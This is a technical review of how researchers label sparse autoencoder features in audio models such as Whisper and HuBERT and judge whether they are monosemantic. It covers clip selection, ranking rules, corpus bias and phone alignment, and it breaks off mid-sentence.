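# Labelling and Measuring the Monosemanticity of Sparse Features in Audio Models

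## Audio encoders, sparse features and what monosemantic means

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts a person can describe. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. The technique matured on language models, where it has produced dictionaries of millions of "features", each ideally responding to one recognisable thing, such as the colour red or words of praise. Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on speech recognisers, general audio encoders, language models that accept audio, and speech generators.

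Features are usually harder to label in audio models than in text models. Training produces each feature as an unnamed list of numbers, and the moments of audio that activate it have no words attached. Someone has to work out what each feature responds to, and whether it responds to one thing or several.

### From sound to frames

Whisper, a speech transcription model that OpenAI released in 2022, is one of two speech models that recur throughout this research. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio paired with transcripts (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Its encoder turns sound into internal vectors, and its decoder generates text from them. Interpretability researchers mostly study the encoder.

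Whisper takes audio at 16,000 samples per second and converts it to a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands. The table has one column every 10 milliseconds, and each column covers a 25-millisecond window. Two convolution layers (small filters that slide along the time axis) then process the columns. The second layer moves two columns at a time, which halves their number and leaves one vector per 20 milliseconds. Whisper works on 30-second segments, so each segment becomes 1,500 time steps, called frames, with one vector each. In the Small version, each vector has 768 numbers, so *WhiSQA* (2025), which predicts speech quality from Whisper's activity, treats each encoder layer's output as a 768 by 1,500 array.

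HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same frame rate by passing the raw waveform through seven convolution layers whose step sizes multiply to 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds. Each frame leaving these layers depends on 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds of sound. Training used no transcripts. A clustering algorithm first sorted short stretches of speech into 100 groups by simple acoustic measurements. Hsu and colleagues then hid spans of frames and trained the model to predict each hidden frame's group from the surrounding frames. For a second round, they replaced the groups with 500 new ones computed from the first model's internal activity. HuBERT Base, like Whisper Small, has 12 transformer layers and represents each frame with 768 numbers.

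After the convolutions, both models pass the frames through transformer layers, where an operation called attention moves information between time steps. A frame from the middle of the network still has a position on the time axis, but it also contains information from outside its own 20 milliseconds. HuBERT's training requires this, because the model has to predict hidden frames from their context. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) describes how models of this kind encode the neighbouring speech sounds along with the current one.

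### Neurons and directions

Each transformer layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its results back to it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as adding first the output of its attention module, then the output of a multi-layer perceptron. In Whisper Small and HuBERT Base, the residual stream is the 768 numbers per frame.

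The perceptron block expands those 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each one separately, and reduces the result back to 768. A neuron is one of the 3,072 values just after the nonlinear function. Because the function acts on each value separately, each coordinate has its own role in the computation, and it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to.

The same question about coordinate 1 of the residual stream makes much less sense, because one could rotate all 768 axes, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match, and get the same output from the model. Sadov notes in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, a study of Whisper's smallest version, that some training algorithms adjust weights coordinate by coordinate, which occasionally gives the original axes some significance. Still, it is more natural to look for a direction in the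 residual stream, which is a weighted combination of all 768 coordinates.

There may be many more than 768 meaningful directions. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Each neuron would then help encode several unrelated things, and some neurons in Whisper appear to do this. Barez and colleagues describe superposition as a hypothesis. Neurons with mixed responses can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature, and methods that search for directions can return interpretable ones where no superposition exists. An interpretable feature is therefore weak evidence about how the model itself stores information.

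### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The autoencoder takes the vector x from one frame and computes two things:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix W_enc is a learned direction, and multiplying it with x measures how far the frame points in that direction. The encoder then adds an offset, b_enc, and applies the function σ, which sets most of the results to zero. The resulting vector f(x) contains the activations of the sparse features at that frame. The second line rebuilds the frame. Each feature has one column of W_dec, and x̂ is the sum of the active features' columns, each scaled by its activation, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to bring x̂ close to x, usually by minimising the squared difference.

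In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained such autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper Small and HuBERT Base. Their x has 768 entries and their f(x) has 6,144, eight times as many. The choice of σ matters because, without a limit on how many of the 6,144 can be active at once, the autoencoder could rebuild a frame in countless ways and there would be no reason to expect any entry to mean much.

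Early sparse autoencoders added a penalty on the total activation. This makes activations sparse, but it also pushes all of them towards zero, even for features that are plainly present. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. This gives exact control over sparsity, but k is the same for every input, so a frame of silence gets as many active features as a frame of speech over music.

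Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the rule by letting the number of active features vary between inputs. BatchTopK pools the candidate activations of a batch of n inputs and keeps the n × k largest, regardless of which inputs they come from. In their experiments on text, some inputs had a single active feature and others had more than 80. After training, they replaced the pooling with one fixed threshold so that an input's result would not depend on the others in its batch.

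AudioSAE uses BatchTopK with k = 50. A training batch holds 2,500 frames, equivalent to 50 seconds of audio. This gives about 15.4 million candidate activations, of which BatchTopK keeps the largest 125,000. On average, 50 features are active per frame, or 0.8 per cent of the dictionary. When Aparin and colleagues compared features across training runs, they applied the same rule to each recording separately, keeping the top 50 × n values in a recording of n frames. A weak activation can therefore count as "on" in one recording and "off" in another, depending on what else the recording contains. This affects any statistic that counts a feature's active frames.

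The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features and does not measure meaning. There are reasons to hope that each feature found this way will stand for one thing, but the training loss does not show whether a given feature does, so this has to be tested empirically.

### One thing, at what grain?

*AR&D* (Faisal, Ta and colleagues, 2026), a study of an audio-language model, defines a monosemantic feature as one that consistently captures a single characteristic, such as rising pitch. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated characteristics. Under a stricter definition from Barez and colleagues, a neuron is polysemantic only if its activation is large for inputs from two distinct concepts and changing that activation affects the model's behaviour on both. Listening to recordings can establish only the first condition.

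Both definitions leave open what counts as one characteristic. For example, a hypothetical feature might fire only on /s/, /z/ and the "sh" in "ship". These are three phones (speech sounds as a speaker produces them), but they are all sibilants (hissing consonants), so the feature could count as responding to three characteristics or to one.

| Classes used to describe the feature | Where its activations fall | Verdict |
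|---|---|---|
| Individual phones | Three classes | Polysemantic |
| Voiced and voiceless consonants | Both classes (/z/ is voiced, the others are not) | Polysemantic |
| Sibilants and everything else | Sibilants only | Monosemantic |
| Consonants and vowels | Consonants only | Monosemantic, though the description is far too broad |

The feature is the same in every row. Only the classes change. (Nor does the feature have to cover a whole class to be monosemantic over it: this one ignores the "ch" of "chip", which is a sibilant too.)

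An earlier analysis of Whisper's smallest version presented neuron 1 of one layer as polysemantic because it responded to different sounds at different strengths. Sadov found "j" at the highest activations and "sh", "tr", "s", "ch" and "dr" at lower ones, but considered this weaker evidence of polysemanticity than the earlier analysis did. Those sounds all resemble "j", so Sadov thought a lower activation might just indicate less certainty that a "j" is present. The two interpretations differ only on how similar "j" and "sh" are.

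How specific the features are also depends partly on the dictionary size, which the researcher chooses. Sadov's first sparse autoencoder had only 200 entries, and entry 101 responded to both "ch" and "sh". Sadov suspected that 200 entries were too few to give each sound its own. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) formalizes this as feature splitting. A broad feature in a small dictionary is roughly the union of several narrower features in a larger one, with little overlap between them. The same model might thus yield one sibilant feature or three narrower ones, and the larger dictionary would score better when features are measured against phones, even though the model had not changed.

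Any audio feature can be called monosemantic if the class used to describe it is broad enough, such as "sound", but some classes have independent support. Phoneticians call a set of speech sounds that share a property of articulation a natural class. Similarities inside self-supervised speech models often follow natural classes, so such a model could plausibly use "sibilant" as a category. A feature that fired on /s/, barking dogs and piano chords would have no such support. Evaluators can avoid broadening the class to fit the feature by fixing the list of classes before looking at the feature and reporting the list with the score.

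Features can also be narrower than any class on the list. Aparin and colleagues found features that activate mostly on particular vowels, but not on every occurrence of them. Such a feature is pure over vowels, but the label "responds to this vowel" is incomplete because some further condition, perhaps the neighbouring sounds or the speaker, also affects when it activates. That condition may have no everyday name. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network uses consistently but people have no word for, so failing to find a label does not prove that a feature is polysemantic.

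### Why the recipe for text does not carry over

Researchers have a standard method for naming features in language models, which OpenAI first proposed for neurons. They collect the passages on which a feature is most active, mark the tokens (words or pieces of words) where it fires, then show the passages to a language model and ask what the marked tokens have in common. If the tokens are "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille", the answer is clearly French cities, and a person can check it at a glance.

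A frame of audio has only a time stamp and 768 numbers, so there is nothing to mark in this way. Hsu and colleagues point out that speech, unlike text, has no ready-made lexicon of units and no known boundaries between them. Before anyone can label a frame "s", another tool has to identify an /s/ at that moment.

Playing the frame aloud does not help much, since 20 milliseconds is too short for most sounds to be recognisable. Faisal and colleagues similarly note that a single audio token may not contain a complete or meaningful sound. Researchers therefore play a longer stretch. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a speech generator whose residual stream holds both text and speech tokens. They could show the labelling model a marked text token in its context, but for speech they supplied one-second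 clips centred on the active token. Each speech token lasts 40 milliseconds, so a clip spans 25 of them, and the labelling model has to infer which part activated the feature. A clip centred on an /s/ will usually contain a vowel or two and perhaps a whole word.

Even a perfectly placed clip is ambiguous, because sound carries many properties at once. A moment of speech reflects the phone, the speaker, the loudness, the mood and the room's acoustics. Faisal and colleagues give the example of "I'm fine", which is written the same way but means different things when said cheerfully and angrily. Aparin and colleagues could recover the speaker's gender, accent and emotion, and the presence of noise, from the same set of Whisper and HuBERT features. Suppose a feature's ten strongest clips all contain /s/ and all come from one narrator with a bright microphone. The feature could respond to the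 phone, the voice, the microphone or some combination, and a listener could not tell which from those clips alone.

The describer is also a weak point. Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, judged that audio models could not yet characterise features as well as language models characterise text, and instead related their features to measured pitch, loudness and timbre. Koriagin and colleagues used a recent multimodal model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, to label features. In a test on unseen examples, its audio labels did better than chance but much worse than its text labels. Gemini also did the scoring, so the gap may reflect Gemini's ability to interpret audio as much as the features themselves.

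### Three questions about a feature

Researchers can ask what a feature responds to, whether its label is right, and whether it responds to only one thing. Published work sometimes treats an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others, even though they are separate. Aparin and colleagues report a feature that activates on the sound "ba". Their automatic pipeline, which used a captioning model trained mostly on music and environmental sounds, labelled it "a man is speaking". That label may be true of every clip that activates the feature, but it is a poor label because the feature responds to something fairly specific and the label also fits many recordings that don't activate it. The feature may well be monosemantic even though its label is poor.

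A polysemantic feature can also have an exact label, such as "the sound /m/ or a slamming door", which shows that the feature is polysemantic.

The questions also require different evidence. Finding out what a feature responds to requires varied recordings and a way to describe them. Checking the label requires recordings that were not used to write it, including some on which the feature is inactive. Judging whether the feature responds to one thing requires examining both its strong and weak activations, since a feature can respond to one thing at its peak and to several at lower activations. This last judgement doesn't require a label, so a feature can get a high monosemanticity score even if nobody knows what it responds to. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) distinguishes measures that require annotated concepts from measures that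 do not, and proposes one of the latter.

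## Choosing the sounds from which a feature is judged

An hour of audio gives 180,000 frames in Whisper's encoder or HuBERT, and a dictionary has thousands of features, so nobody listens to everything that activates a feature. Researchers label each feature from a few clips. They must decide which recordings to search, how much audio to keep around each activation, how to rank the candidates, and whether to include weak activations as well as strong ones. Any of these decisions can change the label even though the feature stays the same.

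Three audio studies made them quite differently. (CosyVoice3 is the speech generator mentioned earlier, and Qwen2-Audio is an audio-language model.)

| Study | Recordings searched | Evidence for one feature | How it was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aparin and colleagues, on Whisper and HuBERT | 1,000 clips, from three speech and two sound collections | 2-second pieces joined from active frames | Every frame above 0.1 in the feature's top clips |
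| Faisal and colleagues, on Qwen2-Audio | About 118,000 clips of captioned sounds and emotional speech | 4 whole clips | Highest mean activation times share of active tokens |
| Koriagin and colleagues, on CosyVoice3 | A large multilingual speech collection | 1-second clips around the peak | Highest activation on a single token |

### Which recordings to search

The reference set that Aparin and colleagues searched is mostly speech, and they acknowledge that this may push labels towards speech. Suppose a feature responds strongly to doorbells and very weakly to voices. In a speech-heavy corpus, its weak activations will far outnumber its strong ones, and a selection that keeps both will consist mostly of voices. Speech dominated the labels for both models, but this alone doesn't prove bias, since both are speech models and many of their features may really respond to speech.

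A narrow corpus can also yield a convincing label that fails on other corpora. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most activated individual coordinates of a language model's final layer. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Each coordinate showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four corpora. Sparse features may be more consistent than this, but the same check is easy to run on audio by searching each collection separately and comparing the resulting labels.

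Average scores can hide how much a feature's score depends on the corpus. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labelled and scored sparse features of two language models using four text corpora. On the smaller model, the mean score in a test of picking out activating passages stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the corpora, but the scores of individual features varied much more. Two of the corpora were general web text, yet under one scoring method the ten best features on each overlapped less than chance would predict.

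The corpus also has to be large enough for rare features to fire. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) found that 15 per cent of the 131,000 features in a language-model dictionary never activated on 10 million tokens of text. With text closer to the model's training data, the share fell to 1 per cent. A thousand ten-second audio clips would contain only 500,000 frames, so a feature for sneezes might have two or three examples, or none.

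Finally, it matters who made the recordings. FSD50K, a collection of 51,197 sound clips that several of these studies use, comes from 7,225 people who uploaded recordings to the website Freesound. In *FSD50K*, Fonseca, Favory and colleagues (2020) trained a sound classifier and checked it on validation clips, some by uploaders who had also contributed training clips of the same class. Its score (the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0 to 1) was about 0.15 higher than on clips by entirely new uploaders. The gap almost vanished when they kept nearly all of an uploader's clips of a given class in either the training set or the validation set, even though 641 uploaders still had clips of different classes in both. The likely reason is that an uploader's clips of the same class share a sound source, room or microphone, which the classifier had partly learned.

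For the same reason, four top clips labelled "trumpet" are much weaker evidence if one person recorded them all. This could well happen in FSD50K, where a few uploaders supply much of the trumpet material. Speech data has the same problem with speakers. In the accent data that Koriagin and colleagues used for a related experiment, the Welsh and New Zealand groups contained one speaker each, so a feature that separates "Welsh" from other speech could be recognising that person. A label based on such a feature fails when the speaker or uploader changes. Allowing only one top clip per speaker or uploader removes most of the risk, provided the collection records who they are.

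### How much sound to cut out

Aparin and colleagues took every frame on which the feature's activation exceeded 0.1, joined these frames end to end, and cut the result into 2-second pieces for a captioning model. This discards everything that did not activate the feature, which helps when a sound fills only a small part of a recording, but it also destroys the timing. If a feature fires for 60 milliseconds at a time, a 2-second piece contains about 33 fragments spliced together. For a vowel feature, the pieces consist of many people producing the same isolated vowel, which the captioning model may mistake for several speakers in conversation.

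Joining only the active frames works even worse for features that respond to a change. In HuBERT's layer 11, Aparin and colleagues found one feature that fires where speech begins and another where it ends. The beginning of speech is defined by the silence before it, and joining the active frames discards most of that silence. They found both features by averaging one-second spectrogram windows centred on active frames. The averaged spectrogram should have most of its energy to the right of centre for the feature that marks the beginning of speech, and to the left for the one that marks the end.

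The one-second windows of Koriagin and colleagues leave the timing intact, with half a second of sound on either side of the peak.

Half a second may not be enough, because attention carries information between frames. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, measured how far this context extends in HuBERT. They cut each recording to a window around one frame and compared the frame's vector with the one from the full recording. The vector kept changing noticeably until the window was about 4 seconds long, or 2 seconds on either side. A classifier that read phones from the vector needed a window of only about 2 seconds. They also measured how strongly a tiny change at each moment of the input affected the frame's vector. Most of the influence came from the frame's own position, and it fell quickly with distance in both directions.

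A one-second window therefore probably contains the cause of most activations in HuBERT. When the cause is outside the window, the top clips will seem to have nothing in common, and the feature will look polysemantic or meaningless. The risk is larger in deeper layers, since the influence of surrounding frames grew from layer 1 to layer 7 before levelling off. Meng and colleagues left Whisper to future work. The HuBERT figures may not apply to Whisper, because its attention covers a 30-second segment.

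The truncation method could also test a single feature. If the feature no longer fires when the model is run on the one-second window alone, part of the cause was probably outside the window. However, the abrupt edges of the cut could also disturb the activation, so it would be safer to try several window lengths.

### How to rank the candidates

Work on language models often ranks passages by the feature's highest activation on any single token. *FADE* (2025) does this, then samples from the top 1,000 passages instead of taking only the highest-ranked, which may be outliers. Koriagin and colleagues also rank by the activation on one token.

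Faisal and colleagues rank whole clips and argue that strength alone is a poor guide for audio, because a short burst of activation does not show that the feature is present throughout the clip. For a clip of T tokens, with activation z_t at token t, they compute:

μ = (z_1 + … + z_T) / T

c = (number of tokens with z_t > 0) / T

r = μ · c

Here μ is the mean activation, c is the coverage (the share of tokens on which the feature is active), and r is the score that ranks the clips. The mean already includes coverage. If a is the average activation over the active tokens only, then μ = a · c, and so

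r = a · c²

Coverage counts twice and strength once, which favours long sounds. For example, in one 100-token clip, a plosive (a burst consonant such as /p/) might activate the feature at 10 on five tokens, while in another clip of the same length, steady rain activates it at 0.8 on fifty tokens.

| | Plosive | Rain | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest token | 10 | 0.8 | Plosive |
| Mean activation μ | 0.5 | 0.4 | Plosive |
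| Coverage c | 0.05 | 0.5 | Rain |
| Product r = μ · c | 0.025 | 0.2 | Rain |

Under the product, the plosive would need an activation of 80 to match the rain's score. It has to be a hundred times as strong as the rain because it covers a tenth as many tokens. A feature that responds mainly to plosives but also faintly to rain could therefore get a label about rain.

The product also depends on how the recording was trimmed. The same plosive in a clip ten times as long has a tenth of the coverage and a hundredth of the score. Clips in FSD50K run from 0.3 to 30 seconds, so for a brief sound the ranking may largely reflect clip length. Cutting all recordings to the same length before ranking would avoid this.

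Faisal and colleagues compared the ranking rules on the 10,231 test clips of FSD50K. Each rule selected clips, a captioning model described them, and a language model summarised the captions into a concept name. The researchers then paired the names one-to-one with reference concepts, counting a pair as a match when its CLAP similarity exceeded 0.7. F1 combines the share of names that were matched and the share of references that were matched.

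| Clips chosen by | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.15 |
| Mean activation | 0.42 |
| Coverage | 0.45 |
| Product of the two | 0.60 |

The gap between random clips and any of the activation-based rules is large and hard to explain away. The product's advantage over either of its two factors is also sizeable, but its cause is less clear. The captioning model receives the whole clip and is more likely to mention a sound that fills it, so the product may do better partly because it selects clips that are easy to caption. FSD50K's labels also apply to whole clips, with no start or end times. The result supports using the product for lasting sounds such as rain or applause, but provides little evidence about phones, clicks or other brief events, for which ranking by the peak seems better.

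The paper's tables also appear to contain a mistake. One table gives monosemanticity scores of 9.17, 9.31 and 9.33 for layers 5, 16 and 26, and another gives the same three scores for three dictionary sizes at layer 26. At least one table must be mislabelled. The F1 figures come from the same table as the suspect scores and nobody appears to have replicated them, though the mistake doesn't directly affect them.

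### Strong and weak activations

The Whisper neuron that responded to "j" at its highest activations also responded to "sh" and "tr" at lower ones. To someone who heard only its top ten clips, it would seem to respond to "j" alone.

Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects labels for more than 500 language-model features. They wrote labels from the top examples only, from a random sample of activating examples, and from a sample spread evenly over the ten deciles of activation, then evaluated all the labels on examples from every decile. Labels from top examples were concise and worked well for ruling out passages that did not activate the feature, but they missed many weaker activations. Labels from the whole range covered weak activations better but were sometimes too broad to be informative. On average the broader samples gave better labels, with little difference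 between the random and evenly spread samples.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes each label from both the top examples (up to ten) and five examples from each quartile of the nonzero activations. It tests the label on examples from separate articles.

Quartiles and deciles divide the examples into groups of equal size, so they can divide the activation scale unevenly. If nine-tenths of a feature's activations are below 1 and the rest run up to 10, nine of the ten deciles lie below 1. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) reports this problem for an image model, where equal-sized groups crowded the sample near zero and evenly spaced levels gave more informative pictures. Equal-sized groups are useful for showing what a feature usually does. For judging monosemanticity, evenly spaced levels are probably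 more useful because they show how the feature's response changes with activation strength, as long as each level has several examples.

A one-second sound gives 50 frames, and a feature's activation may rise at the start of the sound and fall at the end. Many weak frames will then be the edges of the same events that supply the strong ones, so a sample of weak frames would wrongly suggest that the feature responds to the same thing at every strength. One way to avoid this is to treat each unbroken run of active frames as one event, record its peak activation, and sample events by their peaks.

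Neither speech study in the table above samples the range in this way. Koriagin and colleagues collect the 20 strongest token positions for each feature, write the label from the top five, and test it on lower-ranked ones. If a feature fires on 1,000 of a million tokens, even the twentieth example is in the top 2 per cent of its activations. Their scores therefore measure how well labels fit only the strongest activations.

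Aparin and colleagues include weak frames, but their threshold of 0.1, which they chose by trial, is a larger share of the typical activation for some features than for others. In the middle layers of Whisper, music features have average nonzero activations of about 3 to 6, so the threshold is around 2 to 3 per cent of a typical value. In HuBERT the averages are about 0.4 to 1, so it is 10 to 25 per cent. The evidence for a Whisper music feature will therefore include much weaker responses, relative to its typical activation. A threshold set as a share of each feature's own maximum would treat features more equally.

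Whichever range researchers choose, results from a small sample depend heavily on which examples are drawn. When van der Ben and colleagues repeated the random draw with everything else fixed, the draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in one type of label score on the smaller model, while the design of the sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7 per cent. These results are for text, but an audio label based on four or five clips is unlikely to be more stable. Researchers could check its stability by drawing a second set of clips and labelling the feature again.

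### A first sort into speech, music and other sounds

Aparin and colleagues have about 74,000 features per model, with 6,144 in each of 12 layers. Before any feature is labelled, counting its activations is enough to show which broad type of recording activates it. They gathered six speech datasets, six datasets of environmental and other non-speech sounds, and one music dataset. For every feature, they computed two frequencies in each of these three domains. The frame-level frequency is the share of the domain's frames on which the feature is active. The audio-level frequency is the share of the domain's recordings in which the feature is active at least once.

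The researchers assign a feature to the domain with the highest frequency if that frequency exceeds each of the others by a set margin. The margins are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.04 for frames, and 0.5 and 0.3 for recordings, with larger margins indicating more confidence. The researchers also compared pairs of domains, so a feature could be assigned to more than one domain, but their layer-by-layer figures count only features assigned to one.

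At the audio level, music features made up about 20 to 28 per cent of Whisper's features, peaking around layer 5. Speech features peaked at roughly 13 per cent in the middle layers and dropped to a few per cent by layer 7. But at the frame level, the speech share rose from about 2 per cent in layer 6 to about 3.5 per cent in layer 7. Features specific to environmental sounds were rare in Whisper and nearly absent in HuBERT.

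The music result is hard to reconcile with the automatic labels, in which speech dominated. Music supplied about 45 per cent of the autoencoders' training activations, but the 1,000-clip reference set used for labelling included no collection devoted to music. Some of Whisper's music features may have received speech labels because the set contained little music to activate them. The mismatch between the music result and the labels is better evidence of corpus bias than the labels alone.

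The sort can also miss highly specific features. If a phone fills 3 per cent of speech frames, a feature that fires on every instance of it and on nothing else fails even the loosest frame-level margin, yet a feature active on 45 per cent of speech frames and 40 per cent of music frames passes it. The audio-level count would catch the phone feature, since most utterances contain the phone, but it counts a single faint activation the same as continuous strong activation, and longer recordings are more likely to contain at least one activation.

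The scarcity of environmental-sound features also needs careful interpretation. Aparin and colleagues found that almost all of the sound features ended up in the music set, apparently because they fire more often in music than in the sound recordings. For example, a feature for sharp knocks would count as music if it fired on hammering but more often on drums. This sorting is too coarse to serve as a label, but it is good enough for deciding whether to look for a feature's examples in speech or elsewhere, and whether to try phone alignments or a captioning model first.

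## Labelling speech features with phone alignments and acoustic measurements

A feature that fires mostly in speech may respond to a particular phone. If researchers know which phone is present in every frame, they can check this by counting how often the feature is active on each phone. The count covers every frame in the corpus, so researchers don't have to choose clips, but the result depends on how accurate the phone labels are and how the counts are turned into a score.

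### How forced alignment works

Phone labels usually come from forced alignment, which uses a recording and its transcript to estimate when each phone begins and ends. The most widely used tool is the Montreal Forced Aligner (MFA). McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026) describe its current version in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*.

The aligner first converts the transcript to phones by looking up each word in a pronunciation dictionary, which lists "see" as /s/ followed by the vowel "ee". If the dictionary lacks a word, a separate model predicts the pronunciation from the spelling. If the dictionary lists several pronunciations, the aligner picks the one that best fits the recording.

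Aligners of this type typically cut the recording into 10-millisecond steps. An acoustic model then estimates how probable the sound in each step would be if the speaker were producing a given phone.

With these scores, the aligner searches for the best path, which is the assignment of steps to phones that makes the whole recording most probable while keeping the phones in transcript order. If o_t is the sound at step t and a_t is the phone assigned to it, the aligner maximises

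log p(o_1 | a_1) + log p(o_2 | a_2) + … + log p(o_T | a_T)

plus terms for how likely each phone is to continue or to give way to the next. Take a 50-millisecond recording of "see" with these made-up log-probabilities:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /s/ | −1 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −5 |
| "ee" | −5 | −4 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

The total is −7 if /s/ ends after step 2, −6 if it ends after step 3, and −9 if it ends after step 4. The aligner therefore puts the boundary after step 3, at 30 milliseconds.

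The acoustic model can learn without hand-placed boundaries. In the standard recipe, which *Noise-Robust Forced Alignment for Spontaneous Speech* (2026) follows, the first alignment divides each recording equally among its phones. Most of those boundaries are wrong, but a model trained on them can produce a somewhat better alignment, and 40 rounds of training and realignment follow. MFA then trains models that account for neighbouring phones and for differences between speakers.

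Finally, researchers transfer the labels to the speech model's frames. *Comparison of sEMG Encoding Accuracy Across Speech Modes* (2026), which relates phones to muscle activity, repeats each phone's label across its span at 50 frames per second. A frame that straddles a boundary can take the label of the phone at its centre. HuBERT's frame i, counting from zero, starts at 20i milliseconds and lasts 25, so its centre is at 20i + 12.5. Looking up the phone at 20i instead would shift every label by 12.5 milliseconds, more than half the 20-millisecond step between frames.

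### How accurate the boundaries are

McAuliffe and colleagues compared MFA's phone boundaries with hand-corrected ones in two English collections, TIMIT (read sentences) and Buckeye (conversation). These are the results for their model that uses ARPAbet, a standard set of symbols for the phonemes of American English:

| | TIMIT | Buckeye |
|---|---|---|
| Mean boundary error | 12.1 ms | 13.9 ms |
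| Within 10 ms | 62% | 63% |
| Within 25 ms | 84% | 84% |
| Within 50 ms | 97% | 96% |

An error of 12 milliseconds is less than one frame, but it is a sizeable part of a phone. The average phone in TIMIT lasts 83 milliseconds, or about four frames, according to Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*. With roughly one boundary per phone, about 15 per cent of the audio gets a neighbouring phone's label. A feature that detected an average-length phone perfectly would therefore appear to be right on only about 85 per cent of its active frames. This percentage would be lower for shorter phones.

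Conversation is harder to align than the table suggests, because McAuliffe and colleagues removed Buckeye utterances of three words or fewer and those with cut-off or unknown words. An earlier comparison, *Tradition or Innovation* (2024), found that MFA placed phones clearly better in TIMIT than in Buckeye. Telephone speech is harder still. In *Where Words Begin and End* (2026), MFA's mean error on word boundaries was 19.1 milliseconds in TIMIT and 36.5 in Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. But 64 per cent of the Switchboard boundaries were within 20 milliseconds, so a small number of very large errors must account for much of the average.

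Many of the worst alignment errors come from the transcript, which MFA assumes is correct. McAuliffe and colleagues warn that even a small mistake in it can sometimes cause a catastrophic misalignment. MFA outputs quality measures for each utterance, so researchers can discard the least plausible alignments before counting anything.

Sounds that are not words also need labels. If the aligner has no unit for laughter, it has to treat a laugh as silence or as part of a phone, and a feature that responds to laughter will get the wrong label. *Noise-Robust Forced Alignment for Spontaneous Speech* adds units for "uh", "um" and twelve vocal events, including laughter, breaths and coughs.

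### Hand-labelled speech and phone recognisers

TIMIT is useful because people have corrected its phone boundaries by hand, but it contains only 5.4 hours of read English from 630 speakers. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite estimates that a trained phonetician needs 40 to 100 hours to transcribe one hour of speech, so labelling a collection of this size would take at least 200 hours. Hand labels also contain errors, since even experienced transcribers sometimes disagree about phones and boundaries.

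Without a transcript, the phones must come from an automatic phone recogniser. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how much this reduces alignment accuracy by giving MFA either the correct phones or a recogniser's output. They scored the boundaries with the R-value, which increases with boundaries placed within 20 milliseconds of the true ones and decreases with extra boundaries. A perfect score is 100.

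| Phones given to MFA | TIMIT | Buckeye |
|---|---|---|
| Correct phones | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| Output of KoelLabs-XLSR, an English recogniser | 81.7 | 83.1 |
| Output of PhoneticXeus, a multilingual recogniser | 78.7 | 76.9 |

With a good English recogniser, working without a transcript lowers the score by less than one point. Other kinds of speech can be much harder to align. On Tamil speakers with dysarthria, a motor speech disorder, MFA scored only 53.1 even with the correct phones.

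A recogniser's own timings are less reliable than MFA's. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained two models on TIMIT, one with CTC, a common training objective for recognisers, and one to label every frame. The CTC model recognised TIMIT's phones slightly better (an error rate of 7.2 against 8.7) but located their boundaries far less accurately (an R-value of 70.6 against 89.6). CTC trains a model to output the right sequence of phones, and very different timings can produce the same loss.

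Labels from recognisers can also make the evidence circular. Bharadwaj and colleagues built their recognisers on WavLM, a speech model whose training targets came from HuBERT's clusters, as *Improved Intelligibility of Dysarthric Speech using Conditional Flow Matching* (2025) notes. If a HuBERT feature agrees with labels from such a recogniser, part of the agreement may arise because WavLM learned from HuBERT. Hand labels or MFA's simpler acoustic model are safer for studying HuBERT.

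### The phone test on Whisper and HuBERT

Aparin and colleagues used MFA to align 1,000 clips from LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook recordings. They labelled a feature with a phone if that phone accounted for more than 50 per cent of the feature's active frames. They then tested the labels on 1,000 LibriTTS clips, counting a frame as correct if at least one active feature was labelled with the phone present in that frame. For layer 12, the last encoder layer, accuracy was 0.92 in Whisper and 0.89 in HuBERT.

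Audiobooks with transcripts are close to the best case for an aligner. The last layer is also a sensible choice for HuBERT, because *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) found that the final layers of HuBERT and WavLM encode phonetic content best.

The scoring rule, however, is very generous. Suppose m labelled features are active on a frame, and each has the right label with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is right is

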